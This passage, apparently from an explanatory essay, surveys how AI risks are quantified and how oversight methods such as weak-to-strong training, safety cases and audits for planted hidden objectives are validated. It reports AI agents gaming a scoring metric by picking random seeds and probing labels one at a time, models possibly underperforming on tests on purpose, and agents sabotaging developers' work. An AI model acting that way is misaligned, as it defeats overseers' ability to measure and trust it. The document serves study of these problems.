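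The five experts' opinions may also not be fully independent, since members of each group discussed every puzzle before giving their final answers. One participant, who is not included in the table, lowered their estimate for the first puzzle from 75 per cent to 30 after the discussion. The experts also wanted to know how good the company's defences were and how long the attackers had, which the question did not specify.

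In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with nine complete models of different kinds of attack. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, because even one model required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

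Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures only how experts respond to disagreement, so the whole group could still be wrong, and finding that out would take seed questions or something similar. A simpler problem was that one expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

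On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound because the model multiplies its factors, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because five versions of one language model are not very diverse. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the procedure, the prompt even warned the language model that it had been overconfident in the past.

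AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine attack models. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They hope, more modestly, that numbers will show experts exactly where they disagree, as happened in the pilot.

### When one step cannot be judged

Splitting a harm into steps doesn't help with a step that nobody can judge. Suppose an AI agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting an opportunity to sabotage its developer's work, and no one can say how likely it is to take that opportunity. The chance of sabotage could then be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. An analyst who guesses that the agent would take the opportunity 10 per cent of the time will report a 5 per cent chance of sabotage, but the precision of that figure comes from the guess.

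Judging the other steps can still lower the upper limit, though the lower limit stays at zero. If an attempt at sabotage would succeed only 2 per cent of the time, the chance of successful sabotage is at most 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, whatever the agent's intentions.

### Catastrophes without precedent

The problem is more serious for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as the loss of human control over AI. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, argues that a history without catastrophe leaves the probability only partially identified. Any single number then mostly reflects how the analyst describes the world.

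Consider two theories. On the first, AI is harmless until it reaches some level of ability that no system has reached yet, and after that there is a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe. On the second, the chance is 1 per cent. Both theories predict that nothing terrible will have happened so far. Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory 1 / probability of the evidence under theory 2)

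The ratio in brackets is 1, so another quiet year doesn't change how likely one theory is relative to the other. Someone who considers the theories equally likely puts the chance of catastrophe at about 45 per cent, and someone who gives the first theory a 10 per cent chance puts it at about 10 per cent. Even a quiet decade would not reduce their disagreement.

Preferring simpler theories isn't enough to choose between them, because which theory is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. In one standard scheme, every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability. If the first theory is ten bits shorter in one analyst's language and ten bits longer in another's, the first analyst will arrive at 90 per cent and the second at 1 per cent. The essay sets a limit on this disagreement that depends on how many bits it takes to translate one language into the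 other.

New evidence may not resolve the analysts' disagreement either. If a new model discovers many unknown security flaws, one analyst may conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. The other may expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI in time.

Defining the event is also a problem. Some definitions of existential catastrophe refer to the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite record can show that a loss is permanent, since a recovery might come later. Any workable test therefore needs a cutoff, and analysts who choose different cutoffs are estimating the probability of different events.

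The argument about quiet years holds only if the theories make the same predictions until disaster strikes. Quiet years do count against a theory that predicts a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, because under that theory ten in a row would have a probability of only 35 per cent. Theories about AI may also disagree about what we should see before a catastrophe, such as how often models try to deceive their users. The essay's remedy, which relies on such disagreements, is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way seeing it would move their estimates. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million worth of computing resources.

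### Should such numbers guide policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more practical case against these estimates. AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have no past cases to work from, unlike insurers, who can predict car accidents from past ones. They also have no theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with records of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong track records.

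A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck hides the difference. The essay calculates that telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. Seed questions have the same limitation, since they can show that an expert is well calibrated about ordinary events without showing how she treats very rare ones.

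The essay also argues, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that "an expert thinks the risk is 10 per cent" is a weak explanation. It recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and opposes restrictions on AI development because it expects those restrictions to increase the risk.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, and it weakens the essay's case against restrictions more than its case against the numbers.

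A decision may not require a precise number. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. Anyone who trusts the range of 0.25 to 12 per cent therefore doesn't need to know where in it the true probability lies. But the lowest quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero, and the sceptics see no reason to trust the range.

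*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better estimates. The method was inspired by a US programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, bomb size and wind all specified. For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently of that team would estimate the probability and cost of each. If they gave a scenario a 1 per cent chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, it would add $500 million to the expected annual loss.

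An analyst who counts only past events would put that loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under certain assumptions, their process improves on this. The process also states the causes in each scenario, so critics can dispute them. It doesn't answer the objection about partial identification, since underwriters who believe different theories of AI will still give the same scenario different probabilities.

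### Belief and plausibility

Analysts could also report how much they don't know. Lohn (2026) explains this with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls its *belief*. At most four sides have one, since two are known to be blank, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen. In this example, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities in the compatible set.

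Lohn suggests 1/3 as a reasonable single probability, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Someone who assumed that each hidden side was equally likely to have a star or be blank would say 5/12 instead.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first number plus ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

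This can change how a disagreement looks. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference. Lohn points out that the following numbers would produce exactly those probabilities:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
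| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |

In this example, both groups think the evidence for a catastrophe is equally weak, but they disagree about how strong the evidence against it is. Nobody asked the real groups for these numbers, so the example shows only that a probability can hide where people disagree.

The method has trouble combining experts' judgments. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If both count the rest as ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. If both instead count the rest as certainty that nothing will happen, the result depends on how the analyst treats their conflict. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on its absence with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in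 conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that experts are still being asked to put numbers on something unknowable. They may even be worse at estimating plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Plausibility could also be close to 1 for almost any catastrophe nobody understands, which would not help a government decide which ones to worry about. It is still useful to ask, as Lohn wants policymakers to, how strong the evidence for a harm is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is.

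### A bound from plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a way an AI system could calculate, before each action, an upper limit on the probability of harm. They consider a set of theories of the world that are all equally compatible with the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the system uses the highest probability of harm under any of the theories, it can't underestimate the danger.

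Real theories are not equally plausible, so the calculation has to take their probabilities into account. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 20% |
| C | 0.01 | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 7.6 per cent chance of harm. The cautious method multiplies the two numbers in each row and picks the theory with the largest product. That theory is B, which gives a 20 per cent chance of harm.

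The estimate is safe once the true theory has become the most probable one. Let w be a theory's probability and h the chance of harm under it, with c for the cautious choice and t for the truth. Then

w(t)h(c) ≥ w(c)h(c) ≥ w(t)h(t)

The first step holds because no theory is more probable than the true one, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by w(t) gives h(c) ≥ h(t). Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will eventually become the most probable if the observations are independent and all come from the same source, but they don't say how long this takes. If C is true and the data have not yet shown it, 20 per cent is far too low.

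A second version drops the assumption about the observations, which would fail if an agent kept changing its behaviour. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable, adding up their probabilities as it goes. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, and takes the highest chance of harm among those it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the system keeps the true theory throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, if that starting probability was 10 per cent and the analyst wants to be 95 per cent sure, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. Theory C has 0.01 of the total, so the system keeps it, and the limit on the chance of harm becomes 90 per cent.

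Both versions need the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only candidates are that it favours heads and that it favours tails. As the tosses accumulate, the system will swing for ever between being nearly certain of one theory and nearly certain of the other.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions and "died" if a reward exceeded a hidden threshold. With a very small α, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the method rejected hardly any actions, and the agent often died early. With values in between, the agent did about as well as it did under a simpler safeguard that used the average over all theories. So the cautious limit had a guarantee but no clear practical advantage,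 at least in this small problem. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with calculating these probabilities for realistic theories and defining harm.

### Confidence in a safety case

A developer that wants to release a system may present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves. They took a small part of a case that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold.

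To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each of the seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 95 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70 per cent. These figures assume that the components are independent. Without that assumption, the requirement is nearly the same, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent, and the overall doubt cannot exceed that total.

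Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 per cent to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. A full safety case also has many more components. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could help, provided they don't share a flaw. The researchers also found that trying to assign the numbers helps improve a safety case, even if the numbers are hard to defend.

Doubts about a safety case can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose the case puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in its reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall probability is between 0.095 per cent and about 5.1 per cent.

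Anthropic has so far described the risk from its models' misalignment mostly in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that assessment in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

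The sabotage example shows why these two judgments are compatible. There, the low success rate of 2 per cent kept the risk to at most 1 per cent. If a later model would succeed half the time, the limit would rise to 25 per cent, even if the model were no more likely to try. (This assumes that capability tests are accurate, which they may not be if a model can deliberately underperform.)

Outside reviewers also depend on what the developer shows them. For an earlier review, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. In October, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk, so another rating of "low" would be only weak evidence that the risk had stayed low.

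## Testing recovered answers against known truth

An analyst can check whether a method would detect a problem by trying it where someone already knows the answer. The analyst hides a known quantity from the overseer, recovers it from the judgments the overseer is allowed to make, and compares the result with the truth. Seed questions test a judge this way. Lang and colleagues were able to test a whole method in their simulations of the installation assistant because they had chosen the overseer's return function themselves.

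Suppose an AI agent has corrected 100 sets of accounts, and a forensic accountant has checked every entry. The overseers know only that each set has one fewer error than before. With an even background, probabilistic inversion gives a 50 per cent chance that the agent introduced a new error in any given set. If the accountant found new errors in 80 of the sets, the analyst would know the background was wrong for this agent and could adjust it.

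But the accountant was able to check these accounts. The agent may make more mistakes in accounts that are too complicated for her to check, and the corrected background would then be wrong again.

A method can also pass the test by tracking something that matches the truth only where people can check. A model trained to grade proofs may learn to recognise either valid proofs or proofs that mathematicians would accept. If mathematicians supply the test answers, both graders will do well. They differ on proofs with flaws too subtle for any mathematician to find, but the test answers won't mark those proofs as flawed. Researchers can imitate this situation by giving the grader a less expert teacher, whose mistakes they can identify, but then they have to assume that experts miss flaws in the same way.

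### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer might train a model on problems people can grade and then use it on problems they can't. Researchers test this plan on hard problems whose answers they know but leave out of the training.

Results conflict on how well training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones. As *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) recounts, Hase and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on easy data can work almost as well on hard test questions as training on hard data. That year, Sun and colleagues also reported success with a model that learned to grade solutions to easier maths problems and then helped choose solutions to harder ones. But in 2025 Pikus and colleagues found that training on the hardest examples brought the largest gains and training on easy ones brought very little. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided problems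 into five levels of difficulty, trained a model on each level, and tested all five models on an equal mix. The models trained on the two hardest levels could also solve easy problems, but those trained on easier levels did not improve on harder ones.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained models on 802 of the simpler versions of a set of tasks. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on example answers improved results on the harder versions, and reinforcement learning worked best.

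Some of the conflict comes from different comparisons. Training on easy problems can be much better than no training and still much worse than training on hard ones. Overseers who can't mark hard problems don't have the option of training on them, so for them the comparison with no training matters more. The difference in comparisons doesn't explain why some models failed to improve on harder problems at all.

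A change in a problem's form may hinder generalization more than an increase in its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that models had more trouble carrying a procedure over to a different form, for instance from code to another way of describing the task, than to a more complex case in the same form. This is a concern for oversight because a long research project differs from a short exam question in form as well as difficulty.

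*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on grade-school maths with training on very hard problems, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. But a teacher model guided the student throughout. Its guidance on an easy problem may teach the student more than marking the answer right or wrong would, and there might be no such teacher for problems that no one can solve.

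Studies also differ in what they mean by "hard". *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* measures difficulty by how well models do, without asking people. That is sensible for studying models, but oversight depends on what people can check. A model may easily write a program that its reviewer finds very hard to assess.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a test in which a weak model plays the part of the human overseer and a stronger one plays the system that people can't fully judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the steps:

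1. Train a small model on true answers. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true answers, to find out how well the student could have done. This is the ceiling.

The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

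If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that scored 56 per cent, worse than its teacher, would have a PGR of −0.2. Even a PGR of 1 would leave a fifth of the answers wrong in this example, so a high PGR does not mean that most errors have gone. The measure is also unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62 per cent, a one-point change in the student's score would move the PGR by 0.5.

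A student can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. When a teacher mislabels 30 per cent of examples at random, the student can't predict which ones, so the pattern it can learn is the true one. But if the teacher always mislabels one kind of example, the student can learn that mistake too, just as a reward model can learn to overlook vulnerabilities from an evaluator who never notices them. Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This makes it easier for the student to disagree with the teacher, but helps only if the student is usually right when it does.

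*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a teacher that can only guess on the hardest examples and a student with a more powerful design. It proves that some version of the student makes no errors, but showing that training on the teacher's labels produces that version requires further assumptions about the data.

The teacher may also have to label examples unlike those it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds. Human overseers will face a similar shift if AI systems produce work unlike any the overseers have learned to judge.

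The gap in ability between teacher and student also matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. If that pattern holds for human teachers, their supervision will become less useful as AI systems become more capable. But larger students in the same experiments made better use of weak teachers than smaller students did, which offers some hope.

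### What automated researchers found

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, for about $18,000.

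That figure may be somewhat inflated. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the true label. On two other tasks, the agents did not use the teacher at all. They ran the code they were supposed to judge, and they noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, although they had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

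The researchers had also included test data from different sources, a common way to catch shortcuts. This didn't work in maths and coding, because the shortcuts were just as useful on the new data. They recommend testing on entirely separate datasets. When they tested two of the agents' methods this way, the best one also worked for maths and coding. The other relied on the student's unaided predictions. It worked for maths but failed for coding, where those predictions were much weaker.

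Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, includes a link model. It estimates how the teacher's labels arise from the true ones and combines this with the student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and says that reply A is better. If the student has no opinion, the chance that A is better is 70 per cent, so the method keeps the teacher's label. If the student alone would give A a 20 per cent chance, the odds become

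(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 0.58

which is a chance of 37 per cent, and the method now favours B.

The student's opinion serves as the background distribution, and it has to contain real information. Without it, the method could not distinguish a teacher who is right 70 per cent of the time from one who is wrong 70 per cent of the time, because the true labels are missing and reversing them all would explain the teacher's labels equally well. Wen and colleagues tried the method on a larger scale with Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which could have been chance. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, and that letting the model reason first might help.

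### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can be fairly sure of a model's objective if they trained the model to have it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included studying the model's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

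Strictly speaking, the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do but not what it had learned, so they checked that it also exploited supposed reward-model preferences they had never trained it to exploit. Bou and colleagues' audit of toxicity training relied on a similar kind of known truth.

Auditing tools can have blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern. An auditor who builds a tool from a copy of the suspect model may therefore miss traits the two share.

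The value of an audit depends heavily on whether success with planted objectives carries over to real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and auditors raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of models without one. If auditors find 90 per cent of real objectives, an audit that finds nothing reduces the chance from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If they find 90 per cent of planted objectives but only 20 per cent of real ones, the chance falls only to 4.5 per cent. The auditing game can measure the detection rate for planted objectives, but this calculation needs the rate for real ones.

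That figure may well be lower. Researchers choose objectives they can describe in a sentence and usually plant them with brief extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to describe and more thoroughly mixed with everything else the model does.

### Written rules and learned ones

All these tests depend on a way to infer what the overseer can't judge from what she can. Probabilistic inversion uses a link model that someone has written down. The plume equation, for example, turns judgments about widths near the source into a prediction for 30 kilometres, and a critic can say why the equation might fail at that distance. A neural network fitted to the same judgments would also produce a prediction for 30 kilometres, but that prediction would depend on how the network happened to generalise. Many networks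 fit the nearby widths equally well and disagree further out, so they too form a compatible set, from which training selects one.

The advantage of a network is that nobody needs to know the right equation. A network may pick up regularities that no one could write down, while a wrong equation can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Lang and Forré's untested proposal combines the two approaches by having a foundation model supply the features and a written linear rule connect them to the overseer's scores.

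An inversion works in a new case only if the link model holds there and the background is reasonable wherever the judgments leave several values open. Easy-to-hard training will carry over if the model has learned to be correct rather than just to satisfy whoever marks the easy problems. Weak-to-strong training works only if the student already has most of the required ability and human mistakes are as hard for it to imitate as the small teacher's were. Audits need real objectives to leave the same kinds of traces as planted ones.

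Researchers can partly test these conditions by widening the gap in stages, for example by training on the easiest problems and testing on each harder level in turn. If accuracy falls steadily, it will probably fall further on problems that nobody can mark. If it stays level, that is encouraging, but researchers still have to assume that it will stay level on harder problems without known answers. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly observes that AI agents are well suited to tasks with an easily checked score, but that it is hard to design such a task to test whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

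### Can models stand in for expert judges?

AI systems could do more safety research if they could also judge which research is worth doing. Nobody knows which proposals are best, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' judgments in place of the truth.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each prompt. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Afterwards, the figure was 68 per cent for preferences the researcher held with strong confidence.

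Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that other experts would agree with 77 per cent of these, mostly by comparing scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

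The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs, and the worst on about 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points, so most of the models may have done no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. Asking a model the same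 question many times would not correct systematic errors, because it would repeat them.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the experts could confer while the models could not, and that the experts' agreement was no better than chance until they conferred. One of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader thought that neither the experts nor the models had enough time or information, since the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

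The test also leaves out close calls, because it includes only pairs where an expert saw a clear difference. A developer may want the most help with close calls, but experts disagree about them too much to supply a right answer. Even strong agreement among experts doesn't show that the research they preferred would have succeeded.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues instead use later publications as the standard. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of real research but fell far short on concrete approaches. A panel's discussion can't influence these publications, but they show what researchers chose to do, which may not be what was most worth doing.

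### Checking an answer when the truth is missing

Without a known truth, the analyst can still find out how much an answer depends on the assumptions behind it. In the accounts example, the agent fixed a errors and introduced b, each between 0 and 2, and the overseers reported that a − b = 1. With an even background, the average of b is 0.5. The analyst can check this result in four steps:

1. Hold out some of the judgments and try to predict them. Here, the analyst could set aside the number of entries that the agent changed. If a − b is really 1, that number must be 1 or 3, so a count of 2 or 4 would show that something is wrong.
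2. Vary the background distribution. With the three backgrounds considered earlier, the average of b ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, but keeping the agent's changes is always better than restoring the old accounts.
3. Vary the link model. Suppose the overseers notice every error the agent fixed but have only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each new one. Five pairs of a and b now fit their report instead of two. With an even background, the average of b rises to 0.91, and there is a 9 per cent chance that the agent did more harm than good. This link model also implies that over a third of such cases would have counts of 2 or 4, so the held-out counts can help the analyst choose between the two models.
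4. Report what changed and what didn't. The company should hear that keeping the changes was better on average under every assumption the analyst tried, but that it is guaranteed to be better only if the overseers notice every new error. It should also hear that the estimate of b depends heavily on both the background and the link model.
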